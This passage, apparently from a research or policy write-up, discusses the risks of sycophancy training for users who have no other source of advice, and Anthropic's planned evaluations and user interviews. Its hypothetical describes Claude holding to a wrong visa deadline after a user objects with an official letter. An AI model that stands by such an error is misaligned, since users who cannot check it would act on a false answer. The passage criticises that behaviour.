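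Training against sycophancy matters more for people without other advice, since nobody else will question a bad plan, but it also carries more risk for them. Suppose Claude tells someone the wrong deadline for a visa application, and the user objects that an official letter gives an earlier date. A model that has learned to resist pushback too strongly might stand by its mistake, and a user without a lawyer to catch the error might miss the deadline. Claude should instead ask what the letter says.

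Anthropic plans to develop tests for high-stakes areas, paying particular attention to people who have no fallback. It also proposes using Anthropic Interviewer, its interviewing tool, to ask users what they did after receiving guidance. It could also ask whom they would otherwise have consulted, which transcripts can't show. The interviews would be most informative if they included people who had stopped using Claude for advice.
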